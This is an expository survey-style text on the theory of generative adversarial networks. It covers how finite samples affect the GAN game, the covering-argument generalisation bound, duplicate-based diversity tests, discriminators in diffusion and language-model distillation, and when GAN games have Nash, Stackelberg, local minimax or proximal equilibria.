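These theorems are consistent with the cryptographic theorem because their assumptions exclude the generator it uses. Bai and colleagues noted in 2018 that some restriction was necessary, since arbitrary networks can probably compute pseudorandom functions. The generator of Chen and colleagues passes its Gaussian inputs through a ramp that is flat almost everywhere, so vast numbers of inputs produce the same output. The invertible generators that Bai and colleagues define cannot use such a ramp, because their activation functions must have a slope above some positive minimum everywhere.

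The evidence on whether practical generators are closer to the favourable case is mixed. In simulations, Bai and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 50 units to produce points on a circle and on a spiral. The neural net distance and the Wasserstein distance rose and fell together during training, although the theorems cover neither example. For real images, other researchers had found that adversarial training of invertible generators makes the KL divergence very large. Bai and colleagues infer that no invertible network generates such data, so their strongest theorem does not apply.

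Bai and colleagues also report, as an informal observation, that a well-trained discriminator can often still distinguish a GAN's samples from real data. In those cases, adversarial training ended without forcing the generator to fool a network that can separate the two distributions. They conjecture that the lack of variety in GAN samples may come from this failure of optimisation rather than from statistical inefficiency, meaning a need for too many samples.

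## What finite data does to the unrestricted and the restricted game

The results so far assume exact averages over the data distribution p. In practice, a developer computes the payoff from a finite number m of training examples. This changes the target of the game from p to the empirical distribution p̂, which gives each training example probability 1/m.

The solution of the unrestricted GAN game holds for any target distribution, so it also holds for p̂. At equilibrium q = p̂, so the generator has memorised the training set and outputs examples drawn from it at random. The value is still −log 4, and the best discriminator still outputs 1/2 on every training example.

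In the two-point game this does little harm. If 7 of 10 training examples happen to be +1, the memorising generator outputs +1 with probability 0.7, and an unrestricted discriminator scores 0.4 against it on the true data. With 10,000 examples the typical score drops to about 0.01, because the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

### A Gaussian and its own sample

With high-dimensional data, a sample is a much worse substitute for the distribution it came from. Arora and colleagues showed this for a normal distribution in d dimensions whose coordinates each have variance 1/d. Its draws have length close to 1, and two independent draws are nearly perpendicular, so they lie about √2 ≈ 1.41 apart. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between this distribution and a sample of m draws from it is log 2, the maximum, as it was between the fair coin and the normal distribution. The chance that a fresh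 draw lands within 1.2 of any particular sample point is exponentially small in d. If m grows only polynomially with d, almost every fresh draw is therefore at least 1.2 away from all m points, and the Wasserstein distance between the distribution and its sample is at least 1.1.

By this measure, memorising is worse than always outputting 0. The Wasserstein distance from the normal distribution to the single point 0 is the average distance of a draw from 0, which is at most 1.

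The same calculation applies to a perfect generator, for which q = p and the true distance is 0. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between m generated samples and m training examples is still log 2, and their Wasserstein distance is almost certainly at least 1.1. When scores are computed from samples, the memorising generator therefore gets the best score and the perfect one gets the worst possible Jensen–Shannon score. Blurring both samples with Gaussian noise hardly helps if the noise is smaller than a constant divided by √(log m), because the Jensen–Shannon divergence then stays within 1/m of log 2.

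Arora and colleagues say that a distance generalises, with error ε, if its value between p and q is within ε of its value between the training sample and a polynomial-sized sample from the generator. Neither the Jensen–Shannon divergence nor the Wasserstein distance generalises in this sense.

### The covering argument

The neural net distance does generalise. The theorem of Arora and colleagues covers payoffs of the form E_p[φ(D)] + E_q[φ(1 − D)], where φ is a concave function with values between −Δ and Δ and slope at most L_φ. The choice φ(t) = t gives the neural net distance. A pure logarithm is unbounded, but log(δ + (1 − δ)t) with a small δ qualifies, and practitioners often use it. The discriminator has N weights, confined to a ball of radius 1, and shifting them by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr. If the two samples each contain at least

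m = c N Δ² log(L L_φ N/ε) / ε²

points, for some universal constant c, then with probability at least 1 − e^(−N) the best payoff on the samples is within ε of the best payoff on the full distributions. The proof has five steps.

1. Fix one discriminator before drawing the data. Its score on the sample is an average of m independent bounded numbers, so the probability of missing the true average by more than ε/4 shrinks exponentially in mε²/Δ².
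2. Lay a finite grid over the possible weights, fine enough that every choice of weights is within ε/(8LL_φ) of a grid point. The logarithm of the number of grid points is about N log(LL_φN/ε).
3. Add up the failure probabilities over the whole grid. Once m exceeds that logarithm by a factor of order Δ²/ε², the total is tiny, so every discriminator on the grid has an accurate average at the same time.
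4. Take any other discriminator and its nearest grid point. Their values of φ(D) differ by at most ε/8 at each input, so their averages differ by at most ε/8 on the sample and ε/8 on the full distribution. The error is at most ε/4 + ε/8 + ε/8 = ε/2.
5. Repeat the argument for the generated samples, which adds another ε/2. If no discriminator's payoff moves by more than ε, the best payoff doesn't either.

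The second step fails for a discriminator that can be any function, because no finite grid covers all functions and the best function for a given sample can spike at the sample's m points. The 1-Lipschitz functions on a bounded region have a finite grid, but the logarithm of its size grows like (1/ε)^d, so the sample has to grow exponentially with the dimension.

The constant L may be exponential in the number of layers, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. The training data can be reused at every step because the bound for the data holds for all discriminators at once and doesn't involve the generator. Only the generated samples need to be fresh. Arora and colleagues extend the guarantee to K training steps as long as log K is at most N.

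The theorem shows how the required sample size scales, but its guarantee rarely applies to an actual training run. For a million weights and ε = 0.1, N/ε² is 100 million, before including the constant and the logarithm, while CelebA, a standard dataset of celebrity faces, has about 200,000 images.

### A short list of outputs is enough

The theorem implies that a discriminator with N weights cannot separate p from a sample of p by more than ε once the sample has about N/ε² points, up to a logarithmic factor. So a generator that outputs only those points comes within ε of the best payoff, however varied the real data are. The points need not include any training images, since any independent sample of the right size will do. Giving the discriminator more training data doesn't help, because the number of weights sets the limit. Unlike the cryptographic theorem, this corollary needs no unproved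 assumption. However, a generator that stores the points as a list needs more numbers than the discriminator has weights.

With an unrestricted discriminator and a finite sample, memorising the sample is the only optimum, and the true distribution gets the worst possible score. With a restricted discriminator and enough data, the true distribution is nearly optimal again, but so are the memorising generator and many other generators with short lists of outputs. Because the payoff doesn't separate these solutions, the generator's architecture and the training procedure determine which one is learned. Bai and colleagues addressed this problem through the architecture. An invertible generator cannot produce a short list, and they showed that for generator classes with well-matched discriminators, polynomially many examples suffice to learn p in Wasserstein distance.

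Arora and colleagues also give a reason to worry less about a generator that misses most of the distribution. If human vision behaves like a network of moderate size, samples close to the data in neural net distance should still look realistic to people.

### Counting outputs with the birthday paradox

The corollary proves that near-optimal generators with little diversity exist. Training might still avoid them, and nobody can check by looking through hundreds of thousands of images. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, give a test that needs fewer images. It relies on the fact that duplicates become likely once a sample reaches roughly the square root of the number of possibilities, which is why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. The test draws s images from the generator, uses a similarity measure to pick out the 20 closest pairs, and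 has a person judge whether any pair shows the same image. If about half of all batches of size s contain a duplicate, the generator has on the order of s² distinct outputs.

They ran it on the GANs of the day:

| Generator | Training data | Batch size at which half the batches contain a duplicate | Implied number of distinct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN | CelebA | about 400 | 160,000 |
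| ALI, which also trains an encoder from images back to noise | CelebA | about 1,000 | 1 million |
| Stacked GAN, cars or frogs | CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) | 50 | 2,500 |
| Stacked GAN, aeroplanes, birds, deer or ships | CIFAR-10 | 500 | 250,000 |

A version of DCGAN with three generators scored no better than DCGAN. The duplicated images were not copies of training images, so these generators lacked variety but had not memorised the training data. Arora and Zhang also trained DCGANs whose discriminators varied about 64-fold in size. The number of distinct outputs grew almost in proportion to discriminator size before levelling off, as the N/ε² formula would suggest.

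That proportionality is the best evidence that the corollary describes something real, though Arora and Zhang call the experiment crude. The absolute numbers fit less well. At ε = 0.1, the corollary guarantees a short list of 100 million images for a million-weight discriminator, and the faces collapsed much further than that. Poor optimisation may have contributed at least as much as the discriminator's capacity. The test can also understate variety, because a generator that produces one image 10% of the time and is otherwise perfectly varied would fail it badly. Arora and Zhang regard such lopsidedness as a failure in its own right, and they found a case of it in a DCGAN, where 43 of 900 generated bedrooms had the same noise pattern.

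ALI's million outputs raised the hope that training an encoder would cure the problem. The conference version of the work, *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2018), proved that the payoff of such encoder-decoder GANs also cannot rule out serious collapse or prevent the encoder from learning meaningless codes.

### The restricted payoff as the better goal

*Parametric Adversarial Divergences are Good Task Losses for Generative Modeling* (Huang, Berard and colleagues, 2017) argues that the payoff of a network discriminator is a better objective than the unrestricted divergence it was supposed to approximate. By this argument, the neural net distance would be preferable to the Wasserstein distance even if the latter could be computed.

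Huang and colleagues base part of their case on the number of examples needed. Estimating the unrestricted Wasserstein distance to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε^(d+1) samples, against N/ε² for a discriminator with N weights. They draw a parallel with structured prediction, where a model outputs a whole sequence or image and a loss function grades it. A more forgiving loss can be exponentially easier to learn from. For a sequence of T bits, an all-or-nothing loss needs on the order of 2^T/ε² examples in one worst-case analysis, while a loss that counts wrong bits needs only about T/ε². They caution that all of these figures are upper bounds, and that a generator may learn well from a badly estimated divergence.

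The choice of discriminator also determines which differences between images the divergence responds to, so it is a way of specifying the task. A convolutional network is fairly insensitive to a slight bend in a pen stroke but sensitive to blur, which is roughly what a person judging pictures would want. Huang and colleagues reduced the generator to a list of 100 adjustable images and trained it on handwritten digits against three discriminators. Against a linear discriminator, all 100 images turned into the average of the training set, just as the discriminators wx in the two-point game enforce only the mean. A fully connected network gave mostly blurred or unreadable shapes. A convolutional network gave sharp images, most of them recognisable digits.

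Two larger experiments compared a Wasserstein GAN with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator that maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The GAN was a WGAN-GP, which replaces weight clipping with a penalty on discriminator slopes that differ from 1. One experiment used Thin-8, a set of 1,585 handwritten 8s that Huang and colleagues collected at 512 × 512 pixels. Thin strokes in two images rarely overlap, so pixel-by-pixel distances carry little information. With nearly identical architectures, the GAN produced crisp 8s at every resolution, while the VAE's 8s were blurry at high resolution and some looked like two 8s averaged together.

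In the second task, an image is correct if its five digits add up to 25, as they do in 5,631 of the 100,000 possible strings. The models trained on images of 80% of those 5,631 strings, and a classifier read the digits in the images they generated. The GAN's sums clustered more tightly around 25 than the VAE's, though many were still wrong. The GAN also generated more of both the training strings and the held-out strings. The VAE generated fewer of them than a baseline that draws each digit independently, a result Huang and colleagues could not explain.

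These results favour the GAN, but they don't isolate the effect of restricting the discriminator. A VAE differs from a GAN in more than its divergence, and Huang and colleagues attribute part of its blur to the Gaussian noise model in its likelihood. In a more direct test, a generator was trained without a discriminator network to minimise a close approximation of the unrestricted Wasserstein distance between batches. It produced decent but blurry handwritten digits, and nothing meaningful on CIFAR-10.

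### Better Wasserstein estimates, worse pictures

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, took up that comparison by measuring how far the training loss is from the Wasserstein distance. They fixed two sets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and computed the exact distance between them by linear programming, which gave 41.21. Then they trained a WGAN-GP discriminator on the same two sets for 300,000 updates, far more than it would get between generator steps in normal training. After they corrected for the discriminator's slope, its estimates were about a tenth of the exact distance at every setting they tried. Even for eight clusters of points in the plane, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the corrected loss.

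The c-transform gives a more accurate estimate of the Wasserstein distance than WGAN-GP does. It computes, for any discriminator, a companion function for the other distribution, so the discriminator no longer has to satisfy a slope limit. When a generator was trained this way on CelebA, the loss closely tracked the Wasserstein distance between batches, but the generated faces were blurry. WGAN-GP generated realistic faces even though it estimated the distance poorly.

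The number of samples explains some of this. Stanczuk and colleagues drew pairs of batches from one 20-dimensional normal distribution, choosing 20 as a rough estimate of the true dimension of CIFAR-10 and CelebA images. The distance between the two batches should approach 0 as the batches grow, but it was still large with 10,000 points in each. They extrapolated the trend and concluded that reaching an error of 0.1 would take more than 10^20 samples.

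When batches are this far from the full distribution, minimising the distance between them can favour the wrong generator. Stanczuk and colleagues compared random batches of CelebA faces with three fixed batches. The average distance was 47.91 for copies of the average face and 39.44 for cluster centres, each the typical face of a group of similar pictures. A batch of real faces was further away than either, so a perfect generator would have had a higher loss than one that always produced the same blurred face. Arora and colleagues found the same problem in a calculation with Gaussians, where the distance is at most 1 for the constant generator and at least 1.1 for a true sample. In Stanczuk and colleagues' simulations with normal distributions, the constant generator began to have the lower loss at around 15 dimensions.

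More samples would not completely solve the problem. The Sinkhorn divergence, a smoothed relative of the Wasserstein distance, needs far less data, and with strong smoothing, batches of 500 were enough to bring it close to 0 for identical distributions. Generators trained on it still produced blurry, repetitive faces, even when Stanczuk and colleagues dropped the discriminator and computed the divergence exactly for each batch. Their explanation is that all these quantities compare images pixel by pixel, and changing the lighting in an image can produce a larger pixel distance than replacing it with an image of something else.

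The paper's title claims more than its measurements establish. They show that accurate Wasserstein distances between batches, based on pixel distance, make a bad training loss for images, but not that WGAN-GP works well because its estimates are inaccurate. Stanczuk and colleagues suggest that WGAN-GP's success comes mostly from the limit on the discriminator's slope, since in a low-dimensional test this limit also improved the original GAN, whose theory does not require it. An accurate Wasserstein distance based on perceptual similarity might also work well, but they leave that for future work.

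None of this resolves the objection about diversity, because blur is easy to see in a single image but missing variety shows only across many. The digit-sum experiment is the only one here that measures coverage directly. The GAN did better than its rivals on it, but 5,631 strings is a tiny set compared with the range of human faces. A network discriminator seems good at enforcing the features its architecture responds to, but it doesn't seem to ensure variety among the generators that satisfy it, so that variety must have another source.

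### Discriminators as a training loss today

Image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it in many small steps. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists broad coverage of the data and training by stable regression instead of a game among the reasons diffusion models displaced GANs. Diffusion models are slow because each step runs a large network, so developers distil them by training a student to do in one or a few steps what the teacher does in dozens. Some distillation methods again use discriminators. Mao and colleagues describe several such systems for images and one, APT, that generates video in a single step.

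A common design keeps most of the discriminator fixed. In *NitroFusion2* (2026), the discriminator is a frozen pretrained diffusion model with small trainable heads attached to its internal layers, and it compares student and reference samples with the same amount of noise added to both. *Accelerating Diffusion Decoders via Multi-Scale Sampling and One-Step Distillation* (2026) describes a discriminator that uses features from DINO, a pretrained vision network, and credits it with stronger perceptual gradients than an ordinary convolutional discriminator. This approach takes Huang and colleagues' advice further, because the features come from a model already trained on images. It also avoids the pixel distances that Stanczuk and colleagues blamed.

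If the discriminator has a frozen backbone that was trained on other data, only the heads' weights count towards N in the covering argument, so the payoff generalises from far fewer examples. By the same formula, a shorter list of outputs could fool the discriminator.

A teacher can remove the limit on data, since it can produce as many samples as needed. *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) tried both external photographs and pictures from the eight-step teacher as "real" images, and chose the teacher's. Unlimited samples remove the risk of memorising a training set, but they don't solve the short-list problem, which depends on the discriminator's size.

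Many of these systems add a second loss, score distillation, which compares the slopes of the teacher's and student's log-densities. If p is the teacher's density and q is the student's, an unrestricted discriminator's best output is p/(p + q), so its log-odds are log(p/q). The slope of these log-odds is exactly the difference between the two slopes that score distillation estimates with separate networks. *Efficient Hybrid Distillation* (2026) presents this unified view of the two methods and combines them. However, according to *Towards One-step Causal Video Generation via Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2025), with very few steps adversarial losses preserve sharpness and fine detail better than distribution matching, a form of score distillation.

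Score distillation doesn't protect strongly against lost variety either. It minimises KL(q‖p), and a student that reproduces half of the teacher's distribution perfectly and omits the other half has a loss of only log 2. Much of a distilled model's variety probably comes from its initialisation, since the student usually starts as a copy of the teacher. The discriminator then has to sharpen a generator that already covers the data, which is much easier than what GANs had to do in 2017.

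Ye and colleagues (2025) used language models to make a comparison closer to the one Huang and colleagues wanted, between a discriminator and plain likelihood. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, they trained a student on the text of a teacher whose internals they could not access. The usual method maximises the likelihood of the teacher's answers. They instead trained a discriminator to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and used its score as the student's reward. This consistently beat the usual method, and a student with 14 billion parameters became comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on an automatic evaluation of chat answers. Some of the improvement may have come from training the student on its own answers rather than only on the teacher's. An average quality score also would not show whether the student's answers had become less varied.

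As with images, the game doesn't start from scratch. *SODA* (2026) notes that the method needs a warm-up, in which the student imitates the teacher's answers for one pass through the data and the discriminator learns to rank pairs of answers. Even then, the reward changes as the student does, because the ideal discriminator's log-odds compare the teacher's distribution with whichever student answers served as negative examples. To address this, *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) keeps some comparisons in place across updates, while the student still trains on its own fresh answers.

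## How a restricted generator can leave a game without an equilibrium

A realisable game has an equilibrium whenever the discriminator can be constant. Every generator gets the same payoff against a constant discriminator, so a generator that matches the target cannot gain by changing. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *Do GANs always have Nash equilibria?*, prove that the discriminator cannot gain by changing either. In the Wasserstein game, every discriminator scores 0 against a generator that matches the target. In an f-GAN, the payoff against such a generator is the average of h(x) − f*(h(x)) over the data, which is largest when the discriminator's output h(x) is f′(1) at every point.

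The argument fails when no generator can match the target. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can then do better than a constant one against every generator, so a constant discriminator is never a best reply. In any equilibrium, the discriminator must therefore score some outputs higher than others, while the generator must be unable to move its samples towards the higher scores.

Practical generators are usually in this position. When the target is a training set, a generator can match it only by memorising it, and common forms of regularisation prevent that. Spectral normalisation, for example, limits how far each layer of a network can stretch its input. In Farnia and Ozdaglar's training runs, the estimated divergence never reached zero.

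### A generator that is too narrow

Suppose the data follow N(0, 4), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The generator outputs sz + u, where z is standard normal noise. It can choose any shift u, but the scale s must lie between −1 and 1, so its samples have variance at most 1. The game uses the Wasserstein payoff, so the discriminator can be any 1-Lipschitz function.

Keeping the points in order minimises the average distance moved when one normal distribution on a line is turned into another, so the data point 2z moves to |s|z + u. The Wasserstein distance is therefore the average of |(2 − |s|)z − u|. This is smallest at u = 0 and |s| = 1, where it equals the average of |z|, so the minimax value is about 0.798.

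The best discriminator against this generator is |x|, because the data lie 1.596 from zero on average and the samples only 0.798. If that discriminator is held fixed, the generator can lower the payoff by shifting its samples away from zero in either direction, even slightly. A shift of 3 lowers the payoff from 0.798 to −1.405, and larger shifts lower it without limit. But the same shift of 3 increases the generator's distance from the data from 0.798 to about 3.

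The game still has no equilibrium when the shift is limited to the range from −t to t. With |s| = 1, the discriminator's best reply to a shift u is |x − 2u|, which is lowest at x = 2u. If u is positive, the generator then does best to move to −t. The discriminator replies with |x + 2t|, the generator moves to t, and the generator's best replies keep alternating between the two ends of the range.

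If the discriminator commits first and the shift is unlimited, it can guarantee a payoff of 0 by being constant. It cannot guarantee more, because the data distribution N(0, 4) is a mixture of distributions that the generator can produce. Drawing a shift u from N(0, 3) and adding standard normal noise gives N(0, 4), so any discriminator's average on the data is an average, over those shifts, of its averages on generated samples. For at least one shift, its average on generated samples must be at least as high as its average on the data, and the generator can choose that shift. The maximin is therefore 0, and the order-of-play gap is about 0.798. The two-point game with a one-point generator had a gap for the same reason, since a mixture of the generator's choices matched the data but no single choice did.

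### The general result

Farnia and Ozdaglar's theorem covers data from N(0, σ²I), a normal distribution in any number of dimensions with the same standard deviation σ > 1 in every direction. The generator outputs Wz + u, where z is standard normal and the matrix W stretches no vector by a factor of more than 1. The published version also limits the length of u, while the earlier version, *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, leaves it free. Under these assumptions the following games have no pure equilibrium:

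- An f-GAN with an unrestricted discriminator, if the noise has as many dimensions as the data and t²f″(t) never decreases as t grows. The original GAN meets this condition, as do the other standard f-GANs.
- A second-order Wasserstein GAN, where moving mass costs half the squared distance, if the discriminator can be any function that the corresponding duality theorem allows. When the discriminator is a quadratic function of x, the game does not even have a local equilibrium, a pair from which neither player gains by a small change.
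- The ordinary Wasserstein GAN with 1-Lipschitz discriminators, if data and noise are one-dimensional.

Each proof starts with an arbitrary allowed generator and fixes the discriminator's best reply to it. Because the data are wider than the samples, this discriminator gives outlying points higher scores. For the original GAN in the example above, it outputs 1/3 at x = 0 but 0.94 at x = 3 or −3. The generator's payoff against this fixed discriminator curves downwards as a function of the shift u, so it has no minimum at which the generator could settle.

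This game has no pure equilibrium even when the discriminator is restricted to quadratics, which have only finitely many weights. In the game with the one-point generator, by contrast, restricting the discriminator to wx gave a pure equilibrium.

### A generator that is too wide

A game can still have an equilibrium when the generator cannot match the target. Farnia and Ozdaglar reversed the two restrictions, so that σ is below 1 and W shrinks no vector. The generator's distribution is then too wide to match the data, but in both kinds of Wasserstein game the generator closest to the data is part of an equilibrium.

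For example, let the data follow N(0, 1/4) and let |s| be at least 1. The closest generator again has u = 0 and |s| = 1, at a distance of about 0.399, and the best discriminator against it is −|x|. Against this discriminator, the generator does best by keeping its samples as close to zero as possible, which u = 0 and |s| = 1 already does. Neither player can gain by changing its choice, and the value of the game is about 0.399.

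A generator that is too narrow would need to spread in both directions, but a single shift moves it in only one. A generator that is too wide would do best at the centre, where it already is. Mixing does not help the wide generator, because a mixture of wide distributions is never narrower than its parts. Arora and Zhang's counts of duplicate images suggest that GANs cover too little of the data, which is closer to the narrow case, although image networks differ greatly from linear generators trained on Gaussian data.

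### Where trained GANs end up

Farnia and Ozdaglar tested whether real GANs reach an equilibrium. They used a Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, a WGAN-GP, and an SN-GAN, which combines the original payoff with spectral normalisation. They trained each one on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and on the CelebA faces. After 200,000 generator updates, they froze the discriminator and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps.

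In all six experiments the payoff fell rapidly from the start, which could not have happened at an equilibrium, and the images lost their quality completely. The narrow Gaussian generator behaves in the same way. Its payoff improves as its samples move away from the data. Barnett (2018), in *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, proved an extreme version of this behaviour for the original GAN. Against a fixed continuous discriminator on a compact space, an unrestricted generator does best by sending all its noise to points where the discriminator's output is highest.

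The six runs therefore did not end at equilibria. That doesn't prove that their games have none, since training could have missed one.

In *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019) used second derivatives to examine the points where training ended. At a local equilibrium, the generator's loss cannot curve downwards in any direction. They trained WGAN-GPs and GANs with the non-saturating loss, where the generator maximises log D on its own samples, on a one-dimensional mixture of two Gaussians, MNIST, and CIFAR-10. At the best-performing weights the gradients were small, and most of these points were stable, meaning that sufficiently small gradient steps from nearby would lead back to them. But the generator was at a saddle point of its loss, which curved clearly downwards in some directions, even though it produced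 good samples. For the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10, the discriminator was at a saddle point too.

A generator can remain at such a point because the discriminator keeps responding. Berard and colleagues compare this to a ball on a rotating saddle. As the ball starts to roll off, the saddle turns and the slope ahead of the ball becomes uphill. They also constructed an example with two generator weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and one discriminator weight. With θ₁ and θ₂ measured from the stable point, the generator's loss there is θ₂² − θ₁²/2, so changing θ₁ lowers it. The discriminator then adjusts its own weight in response, until moving further in the same direction raises the generator's loss.

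Berard and colleagues question whether a good generator needs an equilibrium, and whether equilibria with good generators exist. Other researchers continue to look for equilibria. *Second-Order Algorithms for Finding Local Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) presents methods that can converge only to local equilibria. On a one-dimensional mixture of four Gaussians, one of these methods found all four peaks, while ordinary gradient training found two. The methods' convergence guarantees hold only near a local equilibrium, so they don't apply to a game without one.

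### Letting the generator commit first

Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019) argue in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* that Nash equilibrium is the wrong standard for GANs because it applies to games in which both players choose simultaneously. A GAN is usually formulated as a sequential game, in which the generator commits and the discriminator then replies. The solution of a sequential game is a Stackelberg equilibrium, which they also call a global minimax point. At this point, the generator minimises its worst-case payoff, and the discriminator plays a best reply to the generator's choice.

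A Stackelberg equilibrium exists whenever the payoff is continuous and both strategy sets are compact, even if the sets are not convex. The narrow Gaussian game has one even with unlimited shifts, where u = 0, |s| = 1, the discriminator is |x|, and the payoff is 0.798. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) uses Stackelberg games as its framework for GANs.

In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the discriminator's current strategy does not by itself keep the generator from moving. The generator is deterred by the best reply that would follow, so the solution assumes that the discriminator can always find that reply. The same problem can arise even when the order of play does not affect the game's value. Suppose the generator chooses a single point g between −1 and 1, and the discriminator chooses w in the function wx, giving a payoff of −wg. If g = 0, every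 w is a best reply, so g = 0 and w = 1 form a Stackelberg equilibrium. But if the discriminator kept w = 1, the generator would gain by moving to g = 1.

Finding a global minimax point is also NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient algorithm is likely to solve every case. Jin and colleagues therefore defined a local version. Let φ(w, θ) be the payoff, with w the discriminator's weights and θ the generator's. A pair (w*, θ*) is a local minimax point if it meets two conditions:

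- w* is a local maximum of φ(w, θ*).
- For every sufficiently small ε, θ* is a local minimum of the largest payoff that the discriminator can reach while staying within ε of w*.

Every local equilibrium is a local minimax point, but the converse is false. For the payoff −θ² + 5wθ − w², the point w = θ = 0 is a local minimax point but not a local equilibrium. If w stays at 0, the generator gains by moving θ in either direction. But if the discriminator replies with w = 5θ/2, the payoff becomes 5.25θ², and the generator is worse off than before. Strict local equilibria and strict local minimax points both require φ_ww to be negative. A strict local equilibrium also requires φ_θθ to be positive, while a strict local minimax point requires the weaker condition that φ_θθ − φ_θw(φ_ww)⁻¹φ_wθ be positive, where the second term accounts for the discriminator's reply.

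The payoff sin(w + θ) has no equilibrium, local or global. Wherever both slopes are zero, the payoff curves the same way in w as in θ, so one of the players is at its worst choice. Yet every pair with w + θ = π/2 is a local minimax point, because the discriminator can restore the payoff to 1 after any small change in θ. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) interprets such points as robust choices, with the generator guarding against infinitesimal changes in the discriminator.

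Some of the saddle points that Berard and colleagues found may be local minimax points, though they did not test for this. The point reached by the non-saturating GAN on CIFAR-10 is not one, because its discriminator was not at a local optimum.

A global minimum on a compact set is always a local minimum, but a global minimax point need not be a local minimax point, and some games have no local minimax points at all. Jin and colleagues give the example of the payoff 0.2wθ − cos w. At θ = 0, the discriminator scores 1 with either w = π or w = −π, and any change in θ raises its score with one of them. The generator is best off at 0 only because the discriminator can choose either reply. A discriminator that starts at π and makes only small adjustments cannot switch to −π, so the generator gains by lowering θ.

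GANs can have the same defect. *Sensitivity analysis of the maximal value function* (2023) gives an example with a one-layer linear generator and a one-layer sigmoid discriminator. The example's optimal solutions fail the first-order condition for local equilibria and local minimax points, which requires both players' gradients to vanish. *Optimality conditions for nonsmooth nonconvex-nonconcave min-max problems and generative adversarial networks* (2022) extends the tests for local minimax points to payoffs with kinks and to players with constrained weights, but these tests do not guarantee that such points exist.

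### The proximal equilibrium

Farnia and Ozdaglar proposed a compromise in which the discriminator may reply to the generator's move but pays for changing. Their proximal payoff, in the form used in the earlier version of the paper, is

V_λ(G, D) = max over D̃ of { V(G, D̃) − (λ/2)‖D̃ − D‖² },

where V is the original payoff, G the generator, D the current discriminator and D̃ its revised version. A λ-proximal equilibrium is an equilibrium of the game with this new payoff. Equivalently, D* is a best reply to G*, and no other generator can push the payoff below V(G*, D*) once the discriminator has made its penalised reply.

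As λ goes to infinity, the penalty for changing becomes prohibitive and the definition reduces to an ordinary equilibrium. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and the solutions are the Stackelberg equilibria. Between these limits, raising λ can only shrink the set of solutions.

To measure the size of a change, Farnia and Ozdaglar average the squared difference between the two discriminators' gradients over the data. They proved that with this measure, the generator closest to the data is part of a proximal equilibrium in two cases:

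- In the second-order Wasserstein GAN with cost (η/2)‖x − x′‖², the result holds with λ = 1/η if the discriminators that are best replies to the allowed generators form a convex set.
- In the ordinary Wasserstein GAN, it holds with λ = η if the optimal transport to every allowed generator moves every data point by at least η/2, and if the gradients of the best replies, multiplied by the square root of the distance moved, form a convex set.

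The narrow Gaussian game meets the condition for the second-order payoff. With η = 1 and the discriminator fixed, shifting the generator by u lowers the payoff from 1/2 to (1 − u²)/2. The discriminator's penalised reply then raises the payoff by at least u²/2, which cancels the generator's gain.

With the ordinary Wasserstein payoff, the same game fails the condition, because transport from N(0, 4) to N(0, 1) leaves the point 0 where it is. A direct calculation shows that this game has a proximal equilibrium only at λ = 0. Against the discriminator |x|, a small shift u gains the generator about 0.4u², while the discriminator's penalised reply recovers only about 0.27u³/λ, so for any positive λ the generator still benefits from a small enough shift. Proximal equilibria are therefore not guaranteed to exist, whereas Stackelberg equilibria are under mild conditions. Whether a proximal equilibrium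 exists depends on λ and on how one measures changes to the discriminator.

Farnia and Ozdaglar repeated their frozen-discriminator experiment, this time minimising the proximal payoff with λ = 0.1. At each generator step, the discriminator could make 50 penalised updates, starting from its frozen weights. The payoff and the images now changed little in five of the six experiments. The exception was WGAN-GP on CelebA, where the payoff fell a third as much as it had without these updates. These results are consistent with local proximal equilibria, but also with the simpler explanation that a generator remains stable as long as its discriminator can adapt.

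Training on the proximal payoff raised the Inception score on CIFAR-10, a measure based on how recognisable and how varied a classifier finds the images:

| GAN and network width | Ordinary training | Proximal training |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, 64 | 4.16 | 4.56 |
| Wasserstein GAN with weight clipping, 128 | 2.52 | 4.23 |
| SN-GAN, 64 | 5.12 | 5.72 |
| SN-GAN, 128 | 5.62 | 6.12 |

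The images looked only slightly better. Proximal training also gave the discriminator 20 optimisation steps per generator update, compared with five in ordinary training, so some of the improvement may come from the extra steps rather than the penalty.

### Choosing a discriminator that suits the generator

Instead of adopting a new solution concept, one can change the discriminator. *On the Nash equilibrium of moment-matching GANs for stationary Gaussian processes* (Zhang, 2022) studies a game in which the existence of a useful equilibrium depends on this choice. The data are Gaussian signals with mean zero and the same statistics at every position. The generator filters random noise, and one setting of its d weights reproduces the true distribution. The payoff is the squared difference between the average features of n real and n generated signals.

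This game would be realisable with exact averages. But a finite sample has chance irregularities that vary by position, and a generator whose statistics are the same at every position cannot reproduce them. Zhang asked for a consistent equilibrium, one whose generator approaches the truth as n grows, and compared three families of discriminators.

If the discriminator measures the signal's average squared component along a single direction, the game almost surely has no equilibrium for any finite n ≥ 2. The discriminator picks the direction with the largest mismatch. The generator can always correct the mismatch in that direction, which brings the payoff to 0, but some mismatch remains in another direction, and the discriminator switches to it.

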